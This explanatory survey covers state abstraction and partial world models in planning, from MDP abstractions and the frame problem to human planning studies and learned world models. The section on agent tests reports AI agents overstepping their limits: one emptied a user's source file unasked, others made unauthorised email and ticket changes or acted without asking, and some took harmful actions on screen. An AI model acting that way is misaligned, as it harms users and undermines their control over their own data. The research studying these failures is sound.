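Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) brought many such methods into one scheme in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same researchers, summarises the scheme's five kinds of abstraction. Each preserves less than the one before, so it can merge more states. The strictest is *bisimulation*. The survey *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) defines it as merging two states only if every action gives the same reward in both and the same probability of reaching each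 merged state.

| What the abstraction preserves | When two states can merge | Is the best plan in the smaller model always best in the full one? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions (bisimulation) | Every action has the same reward and the same chance of leading to each merged state | Yes |
| Action values under every policy | Every action has the same value, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards | Yes |
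| Action values under the best policy | Every action has the same value if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Yes |
| The best action and its value | The same action is best in both states and is worth the same | Yes |
| The best action only | The same action is best in both states | No |

Walsh and colleagues illustrate the differences with an agent on a small grid. Besides moving, the agent can raise a counter or change a colour. Each has d possible values, and neither helps the agent reach the goal. Raising the counter always costs 1, while changing the colour costs more when the colour's current value is higher.

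With d = 100, the full model has 10,000 states for every grid square. An abstraction that preserves all action values under the best policy can drop the counter, leaving 100 states per square, but it must keep the colour, which determines how bad a pointless colour change would be. An abstraction that preserves only the best action and its value can drop the colour too, since the agent should never change it, leaving one state per square. An abstraction that preserves only the best action can also drop one of the two grid coordinates, but planning in the resulting model produces a bad policy.

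An agent can fail with a model that preserves the best action in every state. A simplified version of an example from Jong and Stone shows how. An agent first goes left, for no reward, or right, for a reward of 1. It then presses button A or button B. In the left room, either button gives a reward of 3. In the right room, A gives no reward and B gives a reward of 1. Going left and then pressing B earns the highest possible total, 3.

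B is a best choice in both rooms, so an abstraction that preserves only the best action can merge them. But in the merged model, left and right lead to the same place, and going right gives 1 more reward on the way. The planner therefore goes right and gets a total reward of 2 instead of 3. An agent that already knows the best policy can follow it without knowing which room it is in, but finding that policy requires knowing that the rooms differ in value. An abstraction that also preserves the best action's value prevents the mistake, because the rooms are worth 3 and 1 and so cannot be merged.

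In Q-learning, an agent estimates the value of each action from experience. Walsh and colleagues report that Q-learning converges to an optimal policy with any of the three strictest abstractions. When the abstraction preserves only the best action and its value, the estimates may never settle if the agent keeps changing its behaviour, but choosing the action with the highest estimate is still optimal.

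The coarser abstractions are also harder to find. To know which states share a best action and its value, an agent must already have solved the problem, so the abstraction is of little use unless the agent can reuse it on other problems. Walsh and colleagues propose solving a sample of problems, keeping every variable that is relevant in any of them, and dropping the rest in new problems of the same kind. This can fail if the sample is small or the new problem is unusual. Jong and Stone instead apply each abstraction only inside an optional routine, which the agent can learn to avoid where it works badly.

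All five abstractions require exact equality, which is rare outside constructed examples. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) therefore relaxes this requirement and also merges states that are only nearly alike.

### Details that are safe to drop only one at a time

Suppose a door has an electronic lock and a lamp that is green whenever the lock is open. The robot can ignore either the lock or the lamp if it tracks the other, but if it ignores both, it cannot tell whether it can get through.

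Jong and Stone describe the general case, in which a modeller duplicates a variable that matters. Each copy is policy irrelevant given the other, but the pair is not. If a group of variables is irrelevant, however, so is every part of it. A program can therefore test single variables first and larger groups only if all their parts are irrelevant, but it has to test each group before dropping it. The backward procedure avoids the problem because the variables it leaves off the list are irrelevant as a group.

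### Irrelevant, distant, unpredictable and unlikely

The lamp above the robot is irrelevant even though it is close, and dropping a strictly irrelevant variable causes no error at any distance or horizon. The backward procedure keeps a door at the far end of the building because the robot could in principle go there. Locality lets the robot drop that door, but doing so causes a small error.

Whether a detail is relevant does not depend on whether the robot can predict it. The robot can ignore the images on a television in the lobby, even if no model could predict them. The wait for a lift may be just as hard to predict, but a robot that has to reach the third floor must allow for it, which it can do by giving each possible waiting time a probability.

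Unlikely events need more care, because their importance depends on cost as well as probability. Dearden and Boutilier discuss a factory that has to decide which faults to test for. Suppose a fault occurs in one part in 1,000. If it costs 5,000 to fix later, it costs an average of 5 per part, so a reliable test that costs 1 per part is worth running. If it costs only 500 to fix, the average is 0.5 and the factory should skip the test. Dearden and Boutilier treat removing improbable effects as a separate, inexact kind of abstraction, and they point out that tight bounds on its error are hard to obtain.

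### Details that matter to people

The backward procedure assumes the stated reward is complete. It keeps only the variables that can affect the reward. The agent's actions also change other variables, and people may care about some of those.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) gives the example of a robot that has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. The robot's model covers everything that affects how long the task takes. The shortest route crosses a rug, and pushing the box over the rug makes it dirty. The rug does not slow the robot down, so the backward procedure would drop it from the model, and the planner could not predict the damage.

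An earlier overview, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020), defines negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. These do not always mean that the agent has the wrong goal. In Boston, self-driving cars that were programmed not to hit obstacles stopped in front of seagulls that refused to move. The users wanted the cars to avoid collisions, but the software lacked the knowledge that edging forward would startle the birds, and the developers later added it. Saisubramanian and colleagues also note that side effects are relatively easy to identify when they stop an agent from finishing its task. Designers can easily miss those that don't, such as a dirty rug.

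The rug is missing from both the robot's model and its objective, and these are different faults. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise's *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* describes a truck that leaks oil on its way to a factory. The model records which map squares have oil on them and predicts that a beaver and a raccoon will be unable to cross those squares. The planner can therefore predict the harm, but its objective does not penalize it, because the goal is only for the truck to reach the factory. Conversely, if the objective includes keeping the ground clean but the model wrongly treats leaks as impossible, the planner can choose a leaky route while predicting no oil.

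If a goal leaves out something that matters, simplifying the model for that goal can remove it from the model too. When the goal doesn't mention the animals and the oil does not slow the truck, the backward procedure deletes the oil and the prediction about the animals. If someone later adds the animals to the goal, the planner has to rebuild its model before it can take them into account.

Klassen and colleagues mention several reasons why people leave things out of goals. Users may not think of the vase in the robot's path, may not know which variables the model contains, or may expect the machine to fill in the obvious, as a human helper would. Klassen and colleagues argue that such omissions are more likely with models learned from data, because someone who builds a model by hand has to think about what is in the room. But a learned model may also have a large vocabulary that happens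 to include the vase. They therefore want learning methods to capture more effects of each action than the current goal requires, which gives up some of the benefit of leaving out irrelevant details.

Saisubramanian and colleagues measured what an agent loses when its model leaves out such details. In their box-pushing task, an agent with no initial knowledge of side effects learned from feedback which actions did damage. When its state included the type of floor surface, it learned to avoid most of the damage. In another test, they left out the surface type because it was irrelevant to the task. The agent then received conflicting feedback, because pushing the box was harmful on some surfaces but not others, and its state didn't distinguish them. It avoided side effects less well. The same happened in a driving task whose state left out puddles and pedestrians.

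### When leaving something out of the objective is certain to do harm

The robot gains nothing from dirtying the rug. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse a worse situation, where the things left out of an objective use the same limited resources as the things in it.

In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world. More of any attribute is better for the person but uses more resources. The person gives a robot a fixed objective that mentions only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world until it can raise that objective no further. If the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the robot could reduce it further and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the objective mentions.

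The lowest possible level of an unmentioned attribute may still be tolerable, but if the attribute can fall far enough, the robot eventually drives the person's utility to or below any given level, however low. In their main theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this holds for every incomplete objective of this kind if and only if, for every level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.

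Diminishing returns are enough to meet this condition in a large class of cases. The benefit of one more unit of an attribute, relative to the resources it uses, must shrink towards zero as the attribute grows. Each attribute must also contribute separately to both utility and resource use, and each unit must use at least some minimum amount of resources.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. Suppose the scores start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, for a total of 16, and the system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. The system can first use spare resources to raise both to about 3.7, which brings the total to 19.5. After that, it can raise them only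 by reducing diversity and well-being. It ends with revenue and engagement at 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1, which is lower than the initial 16.

In this setting, the backward procedure would keep diversity and well-being in the model because they limit how far the system can raise revenue. They are missing only from the objective, so a more accurate model would not protect them.

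The theorem is weaker evidence about a robot that makes one delivery and stops. The robot does not optimise its objective to the limit, and a vase in a side room does not use up any resource the robot needs. The theorem's conditions fit a recommender system better, since it may optimise the same measure for years.

### Tests on AI agents

AI agents built on language models have broad knowledge of the world but usually no explicit list of state variables. Their objective is whatever the user asks for. Researchers have recently begun to measure how often such agents damage things the user did not mention.

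*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that write and run code. In one task, the user wants a script that appends one file to another, renumbers the lines and does not append the same text again if run twice. An agent met the last requirement by emptying the source file. The request no longer depended on that file, but the user had not asked the agent to change it.

Across 150 tasks, agents such as GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 did what the user asked 95% of the time on average, but did so without causing the harm in question only 37% of the time. These figures are weak evidence about everyday use, because Chen and colleagues made the tasks by rewording ordinary ones until an agent caused harm, and kept only those where this worked. They used weaker models to find the tasks than in the final test, so the problem persisted in stronger models.

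*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests agents on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The tasks contain traps that can lead an agent to make changes the user didn't authorise. For example, a user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent also comments on a linked internal ticket. Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs overall, and the rates for individual models ranged from 5.5% to 25.9%.

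Much of this came from ambiguous requests, such as a request to forward "the" email from Alice when two emails fit the description. Models acted without asking in 38.8% of these cases, although they were instructed to ask. When the request was clear, 4.1% of the runs that achieved the goal also included an unauthorised change. The test counts any such change, even a harmless one.

The rate of unauthorised changes was 22.1% when the item belonged to a structure such as a recurring meeting or an email thread, and 9.4% when it stood alone. This is a correlation across different tasks, but it fits the idea that an agent does more collateral damage when its actions are linked to more things.

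Another test, *SEAM* (2026), used agents that operate a computer through its screen, in situations where only the contents of the screen reveal that an action is harmful. Adding one sentence about the hazard to the user's instruction, with the screens unchanged, reduced the rate of harmful actions in general-purpose models by 16 to 81 percentage points, to between 1.1% and 22.0%. Letting the models reason before acting also helped. Qwen3.8-Max took the harmful action 91.6% of the time without reasoning and 47.3% with it.

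These models had the knowledge to avoid the harm, and the facts were on the screen, but they often failed to combine the two when choosing an action. A richer world model would not correct that by itself. Stating the hazard does not fully solve the problem either, since two models built for computer use still took the harmful action 71.6% and 50.7% of the time after the warning.

### Penalties for side effects

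One remedy is to penalise the planner for changing things that the goal does not mention. A simple penalty counts the variables that a plan changes. Klassen and colleagues also describe planners that take a list of goals others might have and minimise the number that become unreachable for them. In the oil example, the truck can then clean a few squares so that the beaver and the raccoon can pass. Other penalties measure how far the outcome departs from a baseline, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

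Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a robot keeps every attribute left out of the objective exactly as it was, and the objective assigns the correct value to the included attributes in that situation, any gain in the objective is an equal gain for the person. But they expect it to be hard to keep a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of things.

Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that a penalty for change may also discourage beneficial side effects, because it does not depend on what people want. The agent's behaviour is also sensitive to the choice of baseline and to how the designer measures distance from it. And a planner can penalise only the changes that its model predicts. In tests by Saisubramanian and colleagues, an agent with a baseline penalty performed poorly when it had learned about side effects from a limited number of queries, but sometimes came close to the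 best possible result when it had a perfect model of them.

### Asking people

Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh proposed a planner that asks a person before it alters any feature whose importance is uncertain. As Saisubramanian and colleagues describe it, the planner first looks for a plan that leaves all such features unchanged. If no such plan exists, it asks which of them it may alter. This reduces the number of questions, but the planner can ask only about features in its model.

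Saisubramanian and colleagues let the agent learn a penalty for side effects from feedback and then make a new plan. The user sets a *slack*, which is how much worse the agent may do at its task to avoid side effects. If going round the rug takes ten times as long, the user may prefer to let the agent dirty it. In the tests, learning from feedback that approved or rejected 500 randomly chosen actions reduced the damage considerably. Correcting the agent as it worked needed less feedback but required someone to watch it constantly. Demonstrations were easier to give, but they taught the agent nothing about places the demonstrator never visited.

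Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a person who can replace the robot's objective at regular intervals. Without further assumptions, it is safest to switch the robot off at once, because it might destroy a great deal of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in the mentioned ones. If the robot wastes nothing, the person can do better by naming, in each new objective, the attributes that matter most at the moment. This guarantees improvement as long as some attributes matter more than others, provided the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to react and does not interfere with the updates. Combining the updates with a ban on changing unmentioned attributes leads to the best possible state, again in theory.

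Most of these methods work only if the model includes the detail at risk, but two work without it. In one, which Klassen and colleagues take from earlier work on planning with unknown preferences, the planner offers several very different plans and the user chooses. A user who knows about the rug can then reject the plan that crosses it, even if the model has no variable for rugs. However, somebody has to inspect the plans every time.

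The other method is to change the room. Saisubramanian and colleagues have the agent show a person some of the routes it would take, and the person moves the rug if the expected damage justifies the effort. This works even if every route crosses the rug, and the agent does not have to learn about rugs. The person must be able to foresee the damage from the sample routes and have control over the surroundings, which is more likely in a warehouse than on a public street.

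## Telling what is relevant without considering everything

The backward procedure can drop a variable only after somebody has written down which variables affect which. An agent in an unfamiliar place has to decide for itself what to ignore, and there is an argument that it cannot save any effort by doing so:

1. To leave out a detail safely, the agent must know that the detail is irrelevant.
2. To know that, it must work out how the detail would affect the plan.
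3. Working that out takes the computation that leaving out the detail was meant to save.
4. Leaving out details therefore saves nothing.

People plan routes through cluttered kitchens without noticeable effort, so at least one of the premises must be false.

### The frame problem

The argument grew out of a technical difficulty that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, when they were trying to represent actions in mathematical logic, and called the *frame problem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of two formulas, one for painting an object, which changes its colour, and one for moving it, which changes its position. Suppose someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden. The formulas imply that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because they don't rule out that moving an object changes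 its colour.

One remedy is to add a formula for every non-effect. With M actions and N properties, that takes almost M × N formulas. A robot with 50 actions in a world with 200 properties would need nearly 10,000, almost all of them stating that an action leaves a property unchanged. A single rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary would be much shorter. But the rule has exceptions that nobody can list in advance, such as moving an object into a pot of paint, and in classical logic a new formula can never cancel an old conclusion. Logicians developed other logics in which it can, and according to the encyclopedia, the technical problem is more or less solved.

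Planning programs took a more direct approach. In STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971, the description of an action lists what must be true beforehand, what the action makes true and what it makes false. Nothing else changes, so the program can update its model after an action in a few operations, however many facts the model contains.

This works only if the descriptions are complete. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, a spoon in the cup moves too, but if the description mentions only the cup, the model will still show the spoon in the cupboard. The properties in the model must also be chosen sensibly. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. If a model recorded whether each particle is a fridgeon, switching off the fridge would change an astronomical number of facts.

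The STRIPS rule concerns what an action changes, not what matters to the goal. A planner with correct descriptions of 100,000 objects can update its model with little computation, but it may still have to consider actions on all of them to find a plan.

Daniel Dennett illustrated this remaining difficulty in the 1984 essay *Cognitive Wheels* with three robots that each have to rescue a spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The first pulls out the wagon that the battery is on. It has the information that the bomb is on the same wagon, but does not work out that the bomb will come too. The second tries to work out all the side effects of its actions, and the bomb explodes just after it has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The third sorts the side effects into relevant and irrelevant ones, and is still marking thousands of them as irrelevant when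 the bomb explodes.

Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", and argued that in principle any fact could be relevant to any decision. One reply is to give a robot rules about what is relevant in each kind of situation. Hubert Dreyfus objected that the robot would then have to recognise the situation, which again means picking out the relevant features. Another reply is that people also overlook things, so a robot can stop early and accept some mistakes. Fodor answered that this does not tell the robot which facts to consider before it stops.

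Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, regards such philosophical objections as "merely superficially related" to the original problem. That is fair, because McCarthy and Hayes asked a narrower question. But an agent with a large model still needs some way to find the relevant part of it, and experiments give some evidence of how people do this.

### Choosing the best simplification

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people choose what to include in a model by weighing its usefulness against its size. They call a simplified model of a task a *construal*, and their theory *value-guided construal*. The value of a construal is

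(how well its plan works in the real task) − (number of objects it includes).

The agent computes the plan in the simplified model, but the first term measures how well the plan would do in the full task. In the mazes that Ho and colleagues used, each step lowers a plan's value by 1, so an obstacle is worth including if leaving it out would add more than about one step. Leaving out the wrong obstacle can lower the value by as much as 100, which is the total loss, with their discount factor of 0.99, when a plan walks into a forgotten obstacle and stays there forever.

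In the first experiment, 161 people steered a dot through twelve mazes on an 11 × 11 grid. Each maze had a fixed cross in the middle and seven other obstacles that changed from maze to maze. After each maze, the researchers highlighted the obstacles one at a time and asked participants how aware they had been of each one. People tended to report more awareness of the obstacles that the theory included.

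To test whether people had simply noticed whatever was near their route, Ho and colleagues designed four mazes with obstacles that were far from the best route but important for choosing it. The theory still predicted which obstacles people remembered. It also explained part of the result that two control groups could not. One group saw the same patterns without planning a route, and the other followed a trail of breadcrumbs along a route someone else had planned. Compared with ten other possible explanations, such as distance from the start and standard search methods, the theory was the most or second most important predictor on all nine measures.

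None of this explains how people find a good construal. Ho and colleagues' program tries all 128 subsets of the seven obstacles, plans a route with each and tests every route in the full maze. With 30 obstacles there would be about a billion subsets. They say explicitly that the program is not a theory of the mental process. The main objection in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) is that evaluating even one simplified model exactly requires the full model, so searching for the best simplification takes more work than including everything.

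### Adding an object only when the plan meets it

Chen and colleagues' alternative, the *Just-in-Time model*, rejects the premise that an agent must know a detail is irrelevant before leaving it out. It leaves out nearly everything at the start and adds an object only when the imagined route is about to run into it. In the mazes, it starts with the dot, the goal and the central cross, plans a route as if nothing else were there, and then repeats four operations:

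1. **Simulate.** Imagine moving one step along the route.
2. **Look ahead.** Check the next square of the route against the maze on the screen.
3. **Encode.** If an obstacle occupies that square, add it to the model and plan a new route from the current position.
4. **Forget.** Drop some objects from the model at random. An object is more likely to go the longer it has been out of use.

Suppose the goal is six squares to the right and there is a wall on the fourth square. The simulated dot moves three squares and the check finds the wall. The planner then adds the wall to the obstacles it considers and looks for a way around it. If the new route is clear, the planner never has to consider the other obstacles.

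Chen and colleagues tested the model on the data from Ho and colleagues' experiments. In some of those experiments, the obstacles were invisible until the participant pointed at them with the mouse, which showed what people looked at while planning. The table gives the correlation between each theory's predictions and what people did.

| Measure | Just-in-Time model | Value-guided construal |
|---|---|---|
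| Obstacles revealed, twelve original mazes | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Obstacles revealed, four mazes with distant important obstacles | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Obstacles remembered, the same four mazes | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The memory result hardly distinguishes the theories, because their predictions for that experiment correlate at 0.95. The mouse results distinguish them clearly, but the task suits the Just-in-Time model. Participants could not see an obstacle until they pointed at it, so they could not have worked out the value of each one before choosing which to reveal.

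Chen and colleagues also compared the efficiency of four planners on 40 randomly generated mazes. They tested the two theories, a planner that included every object and one that included a random selection. Each planner's score fell with the length of its route, the number of positions it examined during the search (computation) and the number of objects in its model (memory). The researchers varied the penalties for computation and memory. The Just-in-Time model scored best under most combinations. Value-guided construal scored best when computation had no penalty and memory had a low one. Including every object scored best when computation had a high penalty and memory had a low one, presumably because the Just-in-Time model has to search again whenever it meets an obstacle.

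On average, the Just-in-Time model also included fewer objects than value-guided construal, Ho and colleagues' theory. Value-guided construal assigns a high value to an obstacle that blocks a tempting alternative route, but the Just-in-Time model never adds that obstacle if the first route it tries goes elsewhere.

### Why a partial model can be enough in a maze

Checking one route is much easier than finding the best set of objects. If a route meets no obstacle in the real maze, it works, and the planner needs no information about the obstacles it left out.

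An exact planner could even find the shortest route this way. It would compute the shortest route in the simplified maze, check it against the real maze, add any obstacle in the way and start over. Removing obstacles never makes the shortest route longer, so the first route that passes the check is no longer than the best route in the real maze. Since it also works there, it is a shortest route. The Just-in-Time model does not guarantee this, because its search is partly random and continues from wherever it met the obstacle.

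The guarantee depends on obstacles being able only to block a route, not shorten it. In a building, the planner may also have left out a lift that would have shortened the route. If the planned route uses the stairs, the check will not reveal this omission, because the lift does not block them.

### Predicting where a ball will land

In the mazes, what matters to the answer is mostly what people encounter while simulating, so the results cannot show which of the two people represent. Chen and colleagues used a different task to separate them. Participants saw a ball above a set of fixed obstacles, predicted where it would land, and then had to recall the position of one obstacle. In this task, the Just-in-Time model simulates the fall with some random error and adds an obstacle to its representation when the simulated ball comes near it.

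With 220 participants, the model's correlation with recall was 0.87, against 0.82 for value-guided construal. The theories again made very similar predictions. A second experiment, with 50 participants, used scenes built to include two kinds of obstacle. The ball was certain to hit one kind but would almost always have landed in the same place without it. The ball had only about an even chance of hitting the other kind, but a hit would change where it landed.

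In value-guided construal, the obstacle that the ball hits without consequence is worthless and the one that might change the outcome is important. The Just-in-Time model ranks them the other way round, because the imagined ball hits the first obstacle every time. People's memory of the obstacles had a correlation of 0.84 with the predictions of the Just-in-Time model and −0.65 with those of value-guided construal.

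So people do not seem to identify the irrelevant details and then leave them out. They remembered an obstacle that was irrelevant to the question better than one that was potentially decisive. This is good evidence against the idea that people optimise their models in advance, at least in unfamiliar scenes. Chen and colleagues suggest that in familiar places people may combine looking ahead with knowledge from experience, such as landmarks on a route across their home town.

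The method worked in these tasks partly because objects affected each other only at close range and everything remained visible. The scenes were also static, with one object to track and at most a few relevant obstacles. In the building with the security panel, checking the next square would not reveal that forcing this door locks all the others. A robot also cannot check a door round the corner from where it is, so it has to go there, remember the door's state or guess.

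### Proving irrelevance from the rules

*Task Scoping* (Kumar, Fishman and colleagues, 2020) shows that a planner can sometimes prove a detail irrelevant without simulating what it does. Like the backward procedure, the method starts from the goal and adds whatever can affect it, but it also uses the initial situation, which lets it drop more details.

In one example, an agent in a playroom has to frighten a toy monkey by throwing a ball at a bell, which works only if music is playing. A green button turns the music on, but the agent can use it only when the lights are on. The backward procedure would keep the music, the buttons and the lights. If the music is already playing at the start, task scoping drops all of them, because none of the actions the agent still needs can stop the music. Task scoping also drops the room's thermostat, whatever the initial situation.

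The method examines the rules for actions rather than the individual states, so its running time depends mainly on the number of variables times the number of rules. In a version of the video game Minecraft with about 10¹³⁵ states, removing irrelevant parts of the model reduced the number of states by more than 100 orders of magnitude. The time a planner needed to find the best plan for one task fell from over 57 minutes to just over three and a half minutes.

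Kumar and colleagues prove that the reduced model always preserves an optimal plan, so task scoping cannot leave out anything needed, provided the original model is complete and correct. If a child turns off the music and the model has no rule for children, the plan fails and the method offers no way to recover. To guarantee an optimal plan, the method must also be cautious and keep any variable that could affect the goal, even if no sensible plan would use it.

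### Guessing what matters and checking the plan

A planner can leave out more of the model if it guesses what is relevant. In *Planning with Learned Object Importance in Large Problem Instances*, Silver, Chitnis and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to score how likely each object is to be needed. The planner looks for a plan using only the objects that score above a threshold, then tests any plan it finds in the full model. If it finds no plan or the plan fails, it lowers the threshold and tries again with more objects.

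Suppose the goal is to put block B on block D, but block A is on top of B. At first the planner includes only B and D in its model. Its plan to pick up B fails the test because A is in the way. Lowering the threshold adds A to the model, and the planner finds a plan that works. Block C, which has a score of 0.03, is still left out.

To create training data, Silver and colleagues took 40 small problems of each kind and removed objects one at a time, leaving an object out if the planner could still solve the problem without it. This is the laborious checking described in the puzzle, but they did it only on small problems and used the results on much larger ones. Scoring all the objects in a new problem took a few milliseconds.

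They also tried a simple locality rule, which starts with the objects named in the goal and adds others by their distance in the network of relations between objects. The table gives each method's average planning time in seconds on the problems it solved within two minutes.

| Problem | All objects | Learned scores | Nearest to the goal first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking 100–150 blocks | 7.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
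| Carrying objects with a gripper | 24.5 | 0.5 | 37.6 |
| Transporting cars by ferry | 12.6 | 7.5 | 39.7 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 3.2 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Robot arm among about 1,000 objects | none solved | 2.1 | 8.6 |

Locality was enough for stacking blocks, where the things in the way are on or under the blocks named in the goal. It did badly on the ferry problem, where the ferry has no direct relation to the cars it needs to carry. In the Tower of Hanoi, every object matters, and the learned scores added almost no overhead.

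A solvable problem stays solvable even if the network scores an object wrongly, because every score is above zero and the threshold eventually admits all the objects. The planner then faces the same problem it would have faced without the network. If the network omits a needed object, the planner loses time on failed attempts. However, the test checks only whether the plan reaches the goal, so if the network omits a useful shortcut, a longer plan passes and the omission goes undetected. The method also needs a full model for the test and a complete list of objects.

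### Language models that propose what to simulate

Language models are another source of guesses, because they have learned a great deal about how everyday objects behave. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) use one in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* to propose which actions are worth simulating in the current state, and the planner ignores the rest. The language model's instructions include the rule that a block can be moved only if nothing is on top of it.

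Proposing only a few actions at each step can greatly shorten the search. Suppose only one sequence of five actions completes a task, and a planner tries sequences at random. With 20 possible actions at each step, it needs 20⁵, or 3.2 million, attempts on average. With four proposed actions at each step, including the right one, it needs 4⁵, or 1,024. But if the list omits the right action at any step, the planner never succeeds.

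Khetarpal and colleagues propose giving the excluded actions a small chance. If the planner chooses one of them 10% of the time, it needs about 1,700 attempts when the list is complete and about 62,000 when one of the five actions is missing, both far below 3.2 million. They also describe an adaptive version that does not need the percentage in advance. For a task with L steps, it provably takes at most e(2L + 3) times as many attempts as the best percentage for that task, or about 35 times as many for five steps.

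Their experiments restricted the search to the proposed actions. A simulated robot arm had to move blocks close together, and a language model also predicted the result of each action. With three blocks and a limit of four simulations, a search over all actions never found a successful outcome, while the restricted search needed 2.75 simulations on average. These tests were small, with only four runs per method. In another test, the planner had a perfect simulator but received deliberately inaccurate lists of actions. It failed badly when it had little time to search, because even a perfect simulator cannot help a planner that never simulates the action it needs.

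### Omissions that only the world can reveal

The object-scoring method finds its omissions by testing the plan in a full model. Without a full model, the agent has to test its plan by acting.

In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2026), an agent plans with a language model and a short list of facts it has learned. After each attempt at a task, the language model proposes facts that would have helped. The agent then replays the attempt and keeps only the facts that improve the model's predictions. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, the agent does not know where the holes are. When it falls into one, it adds the hole's location to its list and avoids that square next time.

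On a 4 × 4 lake, this agent earned a total reward of 31.8 over 300 steps. An agent that learned facts but did not look ahead earned 20.2, but this difference is well within the experiment's uncertainty. A planner that searched ahead without learning facts scored −56.2. Finding the few missing facts evidently mattered more than searching further ahead. The agent has to fall into a hole before it can learn about it, which is acceptable in a game but not for a robot near a stairwell.

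In *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a robot guess what its model lacks and check each guess before relying on it. They asked a robot to bring a zero-sugar drink, but its model contained none. A language model proposed that there was one in the fridge. The robot opened the fridge, picked up a drink and found it was the wrong kind. It then made a new guess, searched the kitchen island and found the right one.

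In simulation, planners that could not add to their initial model consistently failed. Planners that treated the language model's guesses as uncertain did better than those that treated them as facts. But Xiao and colleagues assume that the instruction mentions every concept missing from the initial model. A request for a zero-sugar drink prompts guesses about drinks and sugar, but not about whether there is a rug on the way to the table.

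## Learned world models that leave out detail

The planners discussed so far start with a list of objects or state variables and decide which ones to drop. A neural network that learns from camera images isn't given such a list. It compresses the thousands of pixel values in each image into a much smaller set of numbers, its *representation* of the state. The network learns which features of the scene to record in those numbers, and what it learns depends on the training objective, the error that training reduces.

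Suppose a robot arm has to push a small cup onto a coaster while a large screen flickers at random behind it. The camera image has 4,096 pixels, of which the screen covers 2,000, the arm 300 and the cup 20. A typical world model has an encoder, which turns the image into a representation, and a dynamics model, which predicts the next representation from the current one and the arm's action. The planner works only with these predictions, so if the encoder leaves out the cup, the planner cannot take it into account.

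### Reconstructing the image

World models in the Dreamer line have traditionally included a decoder, which turns the representation back into an image. Training reduces the pixel-by-pixel difference between this image and the original, along with errors in predicting the reward. In the robot's scene, an error across the whole screen adds 100 times as much to the total as the same error per pixel across the cup. No model can forecast random flicker, but the encoder receives the current image and can reduce the error by recording the flicker in the representation.

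In *StarWM*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) tested what such a model records. In their simulated world, a geometric shape appears in front of randomly chosen video frames. The agent's actions change its shape, size and colour, but its position is random at every step, so it doesn't help predict the future. DreamerV3 recorded the position almost exactly, but after it had predicted 15 steps ahead, its representation had lost much of the information about the shape.

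*Segment to Focus* (2026) reports a similar result for a different model trained on reconstruction, which reproduced a distracting background video as faithfully as the agent. When the training error covered only the pixels showing the agent, the model drew the agent sharply and blurred the rest. Islam and Huber (2026) point out in *TaskSense* that standard tests often hide this problem because their backgrounds stay still and the important objects fill much of the picture.

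Reconstruction remains popular because every pixel of every image provides something to learn from, whereas the robot may earn a reward only when the cup reaches the coaster. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which introduced DreamerV3, describes an experiment that stopped either reconstruction or the prediction of rewards and values from shaping the representation. The results showed that Dreamer relied mostly on reconstruction.

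A model that keeps details without regard to any task can also learn before anyone has chosen a task. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 this way in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. One network learned to compress and reconstruct video frames, and another learned to predict the compressed frames. The researchers then added predictions of rewards for particular tasks. Most of the video needed no record of the player's actions. Dreamer 4 became the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from recorded play. Obtaining them takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

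### Predicting rewards and values

MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level, has no decoder. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, describe its training:

1. Encode the situation at some moment in a recorded game.
2. Run the dynamics model forward for several steps, using the actions the agent actually took.
3. At each step, compare the predicted reward with the real one, the predicted value with an estimate from later rewards and search, and the predicted action probabilities with those that the search produced.

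MuZero's training objective does not require its model to predict images. If the robot's reward depends only on the cup, training does not penalize the model for leaving out the screen's flicker, however many pixels the screen covers.

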